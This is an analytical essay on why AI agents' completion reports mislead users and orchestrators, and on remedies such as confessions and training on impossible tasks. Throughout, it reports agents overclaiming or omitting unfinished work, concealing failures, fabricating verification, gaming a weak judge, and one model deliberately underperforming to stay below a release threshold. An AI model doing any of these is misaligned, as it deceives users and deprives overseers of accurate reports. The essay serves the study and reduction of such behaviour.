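A user who receives a report that mentions no gap would like to know how likely it is that there is none. The counts that Smyth and colleagues published for OverclaimBench make it possible to work this out. Agents opened every file in 366 of the 1,140 reviews. Their reports on the rest included 213 omissions and 409 overclaims. The number of reports that disclosed no gap is therefore

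366 + 213 + 409 = 988

and only 366 of these, or 37%, came from complete reviews. A user who knew nothing except that 32% of all reviews were complete would have been almost as well informed.

The same calculation works for other tasks. Let *c* be the share of reviews that are complete and *m* the share of incomplete reviews whose reports mislead. The probability that a review is complete, given that its report discloses no gap, is

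*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*)

In OverclaimBench, agents completed 32.1% of their reviews (*c* = 0.321) and gave misleading reports on 80.4% of the rest (*m* = 0.804). If they completed 90% of their reviews and misled just as often about the rest, a report without caveats would be right 92% of the time. If they completed no more reviews than they do now, they would have to disclose about 95% of the incomplete ones for a report without caveats to be right 90% of the time.

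A less honest model can therefore write reports that are safer to believe. GPT-5.6-sol misled the user in 95% of its incomplete reviews, and Grok-4.6 did so in 76%. But GPT-5.6-sol finished more than twice as many reviews, so its reports without caveats were right 42% of the time, compared with 23% for Grok-4.6. Claude Fable 5 had the highest figure, 54%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not open every file in any review, had the lowest, zero.

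The 37% figure is probably too high. Smyth and colleagues put all the complete reviews in one category regardless of what their reports said, so some of the 366 may have included a caveat. An agent was also counted as having read a file if it saw just one distinctive line. Agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs, or about 220. If "complete" meant reading everything, at most 22% of the 988 reports would have been right.

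### More levels and more workers

According to Mises Wire, the economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that officials may have little incentive to pass on the truth, since they win favour largely by pleasing their superiors. He was criticizing the view that each official picks out the most important part of what he receives and sends it up, until the president gets a two-page memo distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence agents. In 1966, a year before he published a general theory of how government bureaus behave in *Inside Bureaucracy*, Anthony Downs wrote about "authority leakage", the breakdown of orders on their way down a hierarchy. An Econlib essay on bureaucratic information gathering argues that information also leaks on its way up.

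The arithmetic behind this worry is simple. If each official passes on half of what he receives, six handoffs leave

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

of the original information, or about 1.6%. This may be no bad thing, because the person at the top couldn't read all of it anyway. The harm comes from what the officials choose to drop. Suppose that 1,000 pieces of good news and 1,000 pieces of bad news start at the bottom, and that each official passes on 60% of the good news and 40% of the bad. After six handoffs, about 47 pieces of good news and 4 pieces of bad news remain. No single official was very biased, but the news at the top is more than eleven to one in favour of good.

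A superior who knows about the bias can try to correct for it if he also knows how large it is. If each of three levels inflates a completion figure by a tenth, the figure grows by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33, so when he hears "80% finished" he can divide by 1.33 and conclude that the true figure is about 60%. But he can't use this method to recover a fact that was left out of the report. Discounting every report by the same factor also penalizes honest subordinates, which gives them a reason to start exaggerating.

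Each added level in a hierarchy makes bad news less likely to reach the top. If each level passes it on with probability 0.8, the chance that it survives three levels is 0.8³, or 51%. Adding workers who report directly to one orchestrator makes it more likely that at least one report is false. If each of ten workers' reports is accurate with probability 0.8, the chance that all ten are accurate is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The orchestrator receives every report and should expect about two to be false, but it doesn't know which ones.

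Both calculations assume independence, meaning that one manager's or worker's behavior doesn't help predict the others', which is often wrong. If every level objects to the same fifth of the news, the first level removes it and the other 80% reaches the top. If each level objects to a different fifth, only 40% reaches the top. The chance that all ten workers are accurate could be anything from zero to 80%.

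Worker agents are especially unlikely to be independent, because an orchestrator often starts several copies of one model. Copies that share a weakness tend to fail on the same tasks. This raises the chance that all ten reports are accurate, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate. If the copies always succeed or fail together, ten matching reports are no better evidence than one.

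### When the boss expects exaggeration

Economists have worked out how much information can get through when a boss discounts reports and a subordinate expects the discount. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. Messages don't directly affect either party's payoff and the receiver can't check them, which is why economists call this cheap talk. The sender wants a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose if fully informed.

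Suppose an employee knows what percentage of a project is finished, and every percentage is equally likely. She wants her boss to believe the figure is 10 points higher than it is. She dislikes missing this target in either direction, since a boss who expects far too much will be a problem later. If he believed exact figures, she would say 60% when the truth was 50%. He would learn to subtract 10, she would learn to add 20, and soon he could learn nothing from the exact figures she gave.

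Crawford and Sobel proved that the employee reveals only which range the truth lies in. If she wants the boss to believe the project is 10 points further along than it is, the most she can convey is whether it is more or less than 30% finished. If she says "less", the boss guesses 15%, the middle of that range, and if she says "more", he guesses 65%. An employee whose project is exactly 30% finished wants him to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so she has no preference between the two messages. Below 30% she prefers to say "less", and above it she prefers to say "more", so her report is true but gives the boss little information.

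The table shows how the most informative reports change with the employee's bias.

| How much she wants to exaggerate | Ranges she can credibly report | What the boss concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0–13%, 13–47%, 47–100% | 7%, 30% or 73% |
| 10 points | 0–30%, 30–100% | 15% or 65% |
| 25 points or more | None | 50%, whatever she says |

Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Haruki Kono and Michihiro Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that these divisions exist, but confirmed the theorem. In this example, the ranges also get wider as the news gets better. Bad news can be fairly precise because someone who wants to look good has little reason to invent it, whereas "it's going well" can mean anything from half finished to done.

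The boss in this model knows exactly how biased the employee is, so the employee's reports leave him poorly informed but don't mislead him on average. The health-care managers Tourish and Robson studied were worse off because they took inaccurately positive feedback at face value. The model therefore helps to explain why reports are vague, but not why people believe false ones. It also fits AI agents only loosely, because an agent's reporting is shaped by training rather than by a calculation about the particular reader, and few users know the agent's bias well enough to correct for it.

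### When silence reveals bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each introduced in 1981. In those models, the sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses, and the result is very different from that of cheap talk.

Suppose a project is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% finished, and the employee can either show the boss an authentic record or say nothing. If the boss took silence to mean an average project, he would guess 55%, so anyone with a project at least 60% finished would do better by showing the record. Once the boss realizes this, he infers that a silent employee's project is at most 50% finished, with an average of 30%, so employees at 40% and 50% show their records too. That lowers the average among silent employees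 to 20%, and the employee at 30% also discloses. The process continues until only the employee at 10% has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the boss can treat silence as the worst possible news.

This unravelling depends on three conditions. The boss has to know that the employee has a record to show, since otherwise her silence might mean she has nothing to report. Showing the record must take little effort or expense. And the boss must be suspicious enough to infer from silence that the record is bad. Subordinates of a trusting boss can count on him not to make that inference.

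An agent's report in ordinary prose doesn't meet the main condition, because an agent that opened 25 files can write that it opened 40. Suspicion still helps with omissions. The users in OverclaimBench had asked how the agent scoped its review, so they could reasonably have treated silence about it as a sign of a gap. That rule would have caught all 213 omissions but none of the 409 overclaims, and it might also have raised false alarms about complete reviews. If the agent's software, rather than the agent, attached a list of the files opened, the case would be much closer to Grossman and Milgrom's, and users could treat a missing list as a warning.

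### Yes men

Subordinates may also report whatever the boss already believes, instead of making matters look better than they are. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains why they may do this even if the boss doesn't enjoy flattery.

A boss who wants an employee to investigate something can't see how hard she works, but he has a rough impression of the answer. If she investigates properly, she will tend to come closer to his impression than if she guesses, because her findings and his impression both partly reflect the truth. He can therefore encourage effort by rewarding agreement. But an employee who has some idea of his view can earn the reward by shifting her report towards it. If she finds that a project will be ten weeks late and knows the boss expects about four, she earns most by reporting a number closer to four, or four itself if she knows his view exactly.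 Paying more for agreement makes her work harder but report less honestly.

Tullock was more critical of bosses. According to an Econlib account of his work, supervisors in organizations without a clear measure of performance decide whom to promote based on factors such as flattery, seniority and popularity. In both explanations, the problem arises because the boss can't measure the work directly. A sales manager with audited figures doesn't need to check a subordinate's report against his own hunch.

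A language model that grades other models' reports could create the same incentive. Without the transcript, it can compare a report only with what it expects of good work, and an agent that has learned those expectations can write a report that matches them without doing the work. An orchestrator that expects a project to be in trouble might also reward exaggerated problems, which a simple preference for good news would not predict.

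### Reviews by agents with subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested how delegation affects agents' reviews. They ran three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models on the five OverclaimBench tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs. In half the runs, the prompt told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work and combine their findings itself. In the other half, it told the agent to do everything alone. All the agents followed these instructions.

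Each model had 100 runs in each condition. Delegation improved the work. The average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the agents became even less likely to disclose the remaining gaps.

| Model | Incomplete reviews, alone | Misleading share | Incomplete reviews, with subagents | Misleading share |
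|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 60.8% | 57 | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 75.0% | 6 | 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 64.9% | 22 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 61 | 95.1% | 22 | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 75 | 93.3% | 64 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47 | 95.7% | 24 | 100% |
| All | 342 | 80.7% | 195 | 93.8% |

The increase in the Claude models was far too large to be due to chance, while the GPT-5.6 models had almost no room to get worse. The number of reports containing an admission fell from 66 to 12.

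A user is still better off with delegation, because there are many fewer gaps, even though each remaining one is harder for the user to discover. By the same calculation as before, when an agent worked alone, 258 of the 534 reports that disclosed no gap (48%) came from complete reviews. With subagents, 405 of 588 did (69%).

The gaps were also smaller when the agent used subagents. The averages imply that an incomplete review then missed about 8% of the files, compared with about 23% when the agent worked alone. An agent may be less inclined to mention a small gap. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in the main experiment, agents that had read very little claimed complete reviews about as often as those that had read nearly everything.

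The main agent may also not have known about the gap. When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 worked alone, all their misleading reports were overclaims. When they used subagents, about 18 of their misleading reports, counting both models, were omissions. A main agent that had received only partial accounts from its subagents might well not mention coverage. But Smyth and colleagues judged only the final reports, so their results can't show whether the subagents hid the gaps or admitted them and the main agent left them out. Researchers could find out by comparing each subagent's message with its transcript, and then the final report with all the messages. This matters because dishonest subagents and a careless main agent need different remedies.

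Other evidence suggests that main agents can be too trusting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. This acknowledgement came from a review by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of its alignment assessment and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos 5 replied that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and mentioned "internal reports and preliminary measurements" of the relaying. Anthropic published the review, called it "broadly reasonable" and said that it plans to analyse settings with several agents in future.

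The card doesn't give figures for how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims or how often those claims are false, so it shows little more than that Anthropic's staff had noticed the problem. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed tasks. If so, orchestrators that use it as a worker will have fewer false claims to pass on, but this isn't evidence that the model checks its own subagents' reports.

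A model may trust a subagent's message more than it deserves simply because of the subagent's position. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), some capable models rejected a false claim when it came from a fellow agent but adopted the same claim when a subagent returned it as a result. Accepting a false claim can do further damage. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) points out that an agent may skip its own precautions after reading that a safeguard is working.

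### What senior agents do with their subordinates' material

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, studied the agent at the top more directly. They wrote the subordinates' material in advance and changed one feature of it at a time, so that any difference in the senior agent's output had to come from that feature or from chance. Eight models took part in more than 12,000 runs, based on public records from three institutions:

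- A judge ruled on a US Supreme Court case in which one side's lawyers had misstated a fact about the proceedings, such as what the lower court had decided. The judge also had the correct record.
- The chairs of an academic conference decided whether to accept a paper. Three reviewers gave generic arguments for the wrong answer, taking the conference's real decision as correct, and one gave specific arguments for the right answer.
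- The chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote a report on evidence from witnesses, two of whom had attached limitations to their claims, such as a small sample.

The agents dealt best with the false fact, repeating it as true in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). That low rate may overstate how carefully they checked, because a model could have remembered a famous case. But the agents seldom told anyone about the error. They named and corrected it in 9% of rulings when given only a basic description of the job, and in 25% when given a list of the judge's duties. An agent that ignores a false statement without reporting it keeps the error out of its ruling, but its superior never learns that the lawyers were unreliable.

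The agents acting as conference chairs did worse, following the generic majority in 48% of decisions, from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of those decisions would have been the same without any reviews, since models that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference's real decision 31% of the time. The majority therefore accounted for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. Removing the reviewers' scores made almost no difference, and adding more generic reviews made the agents more likely to follow them. When Xie and colleagues listed the chair's duties in the prompt, the agents followed the majority in 28% of decisions, which no longer exceeded the paper-only rate.

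An orchestrator whose subagents mostly report success is in a similar position. If nine report that all is well and one describes a specific fault, that report deserves more than a tenth of the orchestrator's attention. The analogy is imperfect because the reviewers were judging the same paper, while subagents usually work on different parts of a task, so their reports don't contradict one another.

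This task also had two levels: an area chair made a recommendation, and a program chair with the same paper and reviews made the final decision. With the basic prompt, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. Even when the prompt told it to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939. This agreement may not be deference, because the same model apparently played both roles and would often reach the same decision twice from the same evidence. Either way, the second level corrected very little. An organization that adds a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes needs one who is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

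The committee reports are the most relevant to admissions. With the basic prompt, 47% of the witness claims the agents cited had lost both of their limitations, with rates ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The list of duties reduced the average to 33%, and most of the improvement remained when Xie and colleagues compared only the claims an agent had cited under both prompts. These rates are better for comparing models than for judging how bad the problem is, because three people labelled a sample of the same reports and their estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85%.

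A sentence such as "I did not open the 15 files in the export and reporting folders" is also a limitation. If an orchestrator drops it, the user's report leaves out something the worker admitted, although neither agent has written anything false. More levels of summary would lose more limitations. If 53% of claims kept a limitation after one summary, and a second summary preserved the same share of those, only 28% would still have one. Xie and colleagues did not test completion reports, so how often orchestrators drop a worker's admissions is unknown.

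More capable models were not reliably better at these duties. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index but last on average across the three tasks with the basic prompt. The study also didn't test the same material coming from equals, so it shows how agents in senior roles handle what they receive, but not whether seniority itself affects them.

### Managers who send work back

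*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether reports improve when a manager agent can send work back, as a human boss who doubts a report can. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Each laptop got two reports, one from a team whose manager could reject work and demand a revision, up to twice per report, and one from a team whose manager could only comment. The teams otherwise had the same roles, tools and models.

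A panel of five language models rated reports slightly more useful when a team's manager could only comment on work than when the manager could reject it, with average scores of 4.72 and 4.62 out of 5. The teams whose managers could reject work also used 51.5% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which was which could not confirm that the comment-only teams wrote better reports. They preferred those teams' reports in 21 of 39 choices.

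Counting words gave a clearer result. Reports from teams whose managers could demand revisions contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than reports from the other teams. The first drafts showed no such difference, so the extra hedging came from revision. When told that something was wrong, the writer mostly left its analysis alone and softened its claims. The typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft.

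This is nearly the opposite of overclaiming, since a hedged report makes weaker claims. It can still leave a superior badly informed, as an employee's vague language does. Some of the extra hedges may have been justified, because a conclusion drawn from a few customer reviews is uncertain. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that counting words can't distinguish honest doubt from evasion.

The experiment also suggests when a manager's objections are useful. The reports' technical specifications were easy to check against the listings, and 85 of the 86 reports got them all right, so managers had almost no errors to correct. On the rest of a report, a manager could offer only an opinion. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the power to demand revisions is worthwhile when the manager can verify something, and propose that a failed check, rather than the manager's general impression of quality,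 should trigger a revision. They did not test this rule, but it fits the conflicting results they cite from other teams of agents, in which a hierarchy helped on questions with checkable answers and a flat structure did better on commonsense and social reasoning.

Prendergast's model similarly implies that a subordinate whose report is judged against his boss's impression has reason to report something close to that impression. A boss who rejects a report without citing evidence reveals his impression. If an orchestrator tells a worker "this looks incomplete" without naming an unopened file, the worker can satisfy the orchestrator by opening more files or by writing a more convincing report.

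## Rewarding and protecting the admission of failure

A boss who can't check a report can still change what a subordinate gains or loses by being honest. Hospitals and aviation authorities have mostly done this by making it safer to admit a mistake. AI developers can go further, because they choose the score an agent gets for each kind of report.

### Hospital units that reported more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School examined whether better-run hospital teams made fewer medication errors. Staff in eight units at two hospitals filled in a questionnaire about their manager's leadership and how well they worked together. Investigators then spent six months gathering data on medication errors from patients' charts and from what staff told them.

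Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. She suspected that their staff were simply more willing to talk about mistakes, so the investigators heard about more of them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results, then interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors.

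This supports Edmondson's explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody independently counted the actual errors, so the better-led units may have made more of them, perhaps because their patients needed more drugs. Staff may also discuss errors more openly in units where more errors happen. Eight units are too few to separate these possibilities.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. She measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Teams that felt safer discussed errors and sought feedback more, and teams that did so tended to perform better. This was again a correlation, and performing well may itself make it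 easier for a team to talk openly.

### Reports that pilots can make safely

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could fine them or suspend their licences. Since 1976, they have been able to report to NASA instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish them. Its analysts read each report, remove anything that could identify the reporter, and send back a slip as proof of the report. They then warn the FAA and airlines about hazards.

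A pilot who reported a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later discovers it by other means. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident is therefore better off reporting it, but no better off than if he had followed the rule.

NASA has received well over a million reports, which shows that people will use such a scheme. The total doesn't show how often pilots make mistakes, because nobody knows how many go unreported. It also doesn't show how much the scheme has reduced accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved at the same time. Some pilots may report mainly when they think the FAA already knows about a mistake, so the protection may bring out less hidden information than the number of reports suggests.

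A 2001 change in Danish law gives somewhat better evidence. Reports from air traffic controllers rose sharply after the law made reporting confidential and non-punitive. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the protection alone.

### Telling agents not to guess

The easiest remedy for an agent is to ask it to be honest. Guo and colleagues did this with three of the models that had concealed failures most often, telling them not to guess or simulate results and to report anything abnormal promptly.

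| Model | Concealment without the instructions | Concealment with them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-terminus | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-k2 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 77.5% | 30.0% |

Guo and colleagues call these reductions "limited" in their abstract but say in their discussion that deception was "significantly reduced". Both descriptions are fair, since the instructions prevented 40–61% of the concealment but left a quarter to a half of failures hidden. The exact reductions are uncertain because the starting rates don't all seem to cover the same tasks. The starting rates for Kimi-k2 and GLM-4.5 match those models' averages over all three kinds of file question, but DeepSeek's matches its average over only two.

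The test also covered only tasks that were bound to fail, so an agent that had started reporting a problem every time would have scored perfectly. A fair test would include tasks with working tools and count the false alarms.

Instructions like these work best when the user can foresee what will go wrong. In OverclaimBench, asking agents to state their scope wasn't enough. An explicit request for a list of unopened files might have worked better, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test one.

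### Training on impossible tasks

A prompt leaves the agent's training as it was. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training by giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. It used three kinds of task in which earlier models had been especially deceptive:

- coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access or far too much work
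- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that was switched off or returned errors
- requests that lacked something essential, such as a question about an image that the user hadn't attached

Because OpenAI had created the obstacles itself, its grader could identify false claims of success. The reasoning version of GPT-5 then deceived much less often than o3 in similar tests. The deception rate fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with GPT-5 in the coding tasks, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% with missing images. In the coding tasks, GPT-5 had a lower rate than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

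These tests closely resemble the training, so the model may have learned to recognize broken tools and missing images without becoming more honest in general. OpenAI also tested the model on AbstentionBench, an outside set of questions that includes many with no good answer, and the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose only from 44% to 53%. This is a different measure, but the small gain is what one would expect if the training worked best on familiar kinds of failure.

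The benefit seems to have extended beyond sabotaged tasks to ordinary conversations, where a program that reads the models' reasoning flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, less than half the rate for o3. OpenAI estimated that 81% of the program's flags were correct, but on a set of examples chosen for testing. The figure would probably be lower in ordinary conversations if deception is rarer there. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement they caused.

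### Later OpenAI models

The improvement was not steady in later models. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 compares the model's reasoning version with GPT-5.1's.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

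OpenAI attributes part of the rise in the missing-image tests to prompts such as "Only output an integer", the same problem that Guo and colleagues had found with fixed answer formats. A user who wants honest reports should therefore allow an answer such as "could not complete". But strict formats can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient.

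The coding result is less worrying than it looks. GPT-5.2 tended to try to write the whole program from scratch when a task didn't match the software it had been given. OpenAI didn't intend this but calls it arguably benign, since the model was making a real attempt at the task.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. To make the forecast, OpenAI had both models rewrite the last response in past conversations and used another model to judge the results. The company warns that it tested many behaviours without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some apparent changes may be due to chance.

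The same system card describes GPT-5.6 Sol changing an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when the model knew it hadn't been. In tests where tools were unavailable, the model recognized this and sometimes planned to be transparent about it, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete. OpenAI had used a very similar situation to train GPT-5.

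Results on OverclaimBench are much less favourable. The three GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, and in 48.4% they expressly claimed that the review was complete. Smyth and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that a narrow correction will solve the problem, since the pressure to appear finished is present throughout training. They also cite research in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training corrected its behaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

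The 93.6% figure doesn't show that OpenAI's training failed. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3 or GPT-5, so the figure might have been higher without that training, and OpenAI may not have trained GPT-5.6 in the same way. The tasks are also different, because in an impossible task something goes wrong that the agent can report, such as a tool error, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent just stops reading without anything going wrong. An agent that has learned to admit that it couldn't finish may not have learned to admit that it stopped early when it could have finished.

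Developers could test this by running OverclaimBench on two copies of a model, only one of which was trained on impossible tasks. They could also train a third copy on long but feasible tasks and reward it for admitting which parts it had skipped.

### How much an admission should earn

A reward for admitting failure could teach an agent to give up too soon. The earlier calculation of when a false claim pays can be extended to show how serious this is. In that calculation, success scores 1, an admission *h* and a detected false claim −*c*, and *d* is the chance of detection. Honesty pays at least as well as a false claim when

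*h* ≥ 1 − *d*(1 + *c*)

Now suppose that the agent would finish the task with probability *q* if it tried, and that trying costs it *k*, perhaps because the developer penalizes long attempts. An agent that tries and then admits any failure scores *q* + (1 − *q*)*h* − *k* on average, while one that gives up immediately and admits it scores *h*. Trying pays better when

*h* < 1 − *k*/*q*

The reward for an admission must satisfy both conditions. The table uses invented values, with *c* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1.

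| Chance of detecting a false claim | Lowest *h* that makes honesty pay | Limit on *h* for trying to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.67 |

In the last row, no single value works, because any reward for admitting failure that is high enough to discourage false claims also makes giving up more attractive than trying. Reading 240 proofs probably falls in this row.

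A developer can avoid this by giving the high score only when the task is impossible. OpenAI could do that because it had broken the tools itself. If the developer also includes feasible tasks and gives no credit for abandoning them, an agent that gives up at random gains little. But the grader has to know which tasks are feasible, and that information doesn't come with ordinary work.

The published tests of GPT-5 don't show whether it gives up too readily. Most used tasks that were missing something essential, so an agent that always gave up would have scored perfectly. For AbstentionBench, OpenAI reports how many unanswerable questions the model declined, but not how many answerable ones it declined.

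The later models seem to have the opposite fault, at least in coding. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persists more than GPT-5.5, sometimes going beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI suspects that this persistence partly explains a rise in serious misbehaviour in its internal coding work, where it has also seen the model cheat and fabricate research results. An agent rewarded for never stopping may have more trouble learning when to admit that it is stuck.

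### A second report that is scored only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid choosing between the two conditions. It separates the admission from the work:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way, for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A new message asks the model for a confession, which is a second report on how it produced the answer.
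3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. That score affects only the confession, so an admission neither lowers nor raises the score for the original answer.

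An agent that gives up gets no extra credit for its work by confessing, but one that cheats keeps whatever the cheating earned and is also rewarded for disclosing it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asked for a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after the first sentence, which has 11 words, a small overclaim. It corrected this in its confession by admitting that it hadn't kept to the word counts.

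OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and fabrication. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all answers, in which case the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

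### Why a model might confess

A model could also try to fool the judge that scores its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a real attempt at a hard coding problem would pass the tests 10% of the time, while a trick would pass 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. Once the model has used it, the model can explain exactly what it did, and a judge can easily confirm the explanation. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, confessing earns more on average as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

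In the earlier calculation, *h* is close to 1 when the judge can easily confirm a confession. With *h* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, false denials are advantageous only if the judge detects fewer than about 7% of them.

OpenAI tested the argument by using a deliberately weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. Some tasks required a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. As training went on, the model learned to trick the judge by adding word-count labels such as "(12)", which made its answers look better than they were. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. When the model had followed its instructions, it usually reported that correctly too, so it wasn't just confessing to everything.

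This is good evidence that reports can stay honest even when the grader is weak. But the task suits the method unusually well, because anyone told that a sentence has 11 words can check by counting. A model that approved a flawed proof would have to find the flaw before it could confess the error, and the judge would have to understand the flaw.

### What confessions miss

According to OpenAI, most of the model's failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions should therefore help more when a model claims to have checked 15 files it never opened than when it misses a security fault in one of them.

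Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training usually made it more likely to admit that it had broken an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. Training had the opposite effect in one test, where the model had read that developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50% and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted that the answers were wrong without saying that it was trying to stay below the threshold.

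A denial is much harder to judge than a confession. If a model confesses that it opened only 25 of 40 files, the judge can check that specific claim, but checking a report of no violations means searching the whole answer for them, the same job that the original grader may have done badly. OpenAI points out that the method doesn't require anyone to label violations in advance. That makes it easier to use on ordinary tasks, but without labels, the judge may reward a false denial that it can't disprove. A capable model could then learn to confess only to what the judge would probably notice.

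Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might honestly answer every question in a confession's fixed form but not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about. They gave confessions to a monitor that tried to detect what had influenced a model's answers. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confessions than with the model's written reasoning, though the tests often concerned the effect of a hint, which isn't wrongdoing that a model would normally confess to.

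A confession doesn't correct the report that the user reads. An agent could write "I read all 40 files" and then confess that it hadn't, and the user would still be misled unless the software showed them the confession. OpenAI presents confessions as an early proof of concept for finding misbehaviour, not preventing it, and used relatively little computing power and data for the training.

### Protection and payment

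The better managers in Edmondson's study and NASA's reporting system reduce what people lose by admitting a mistake, but they don't reward each admission. A hospital that offered nurses $50 for every error they reported would soon receive many reports of trivial errors, and perhaps some of invented ones. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks does reward admissions, so it needs safeguards against agents that give up to get the reward. Confessions are rewarded for accuracy, so an agent that followed all its instructions can earn as much by saying so as a cheating agent earns by confessing.

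Protection alone can work for people because they often have other reasons to speak up. A nurse who stops fearing blame may report an error because she cares about the next patient. Reinforcement learning may give an agent no such reason. Pass-or-fail grading scores an admission no lower than any other failure, but it still rewards false claims of success that the grader misses. Unless the model has learned to value honesty elsewhere in its training, the developer has to ensure that admitting failure earns more reward than falsely claiming success.

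Developers should also be careful about how they count admissions. A hospital that judged Edmondson's units by their reported errors would have blamed the more open ones. A company that ranked the models in OverclaimBench by their number of admitted failures would have put Claude Opus 5 last, although that model had the lowest rate of misleading reports.

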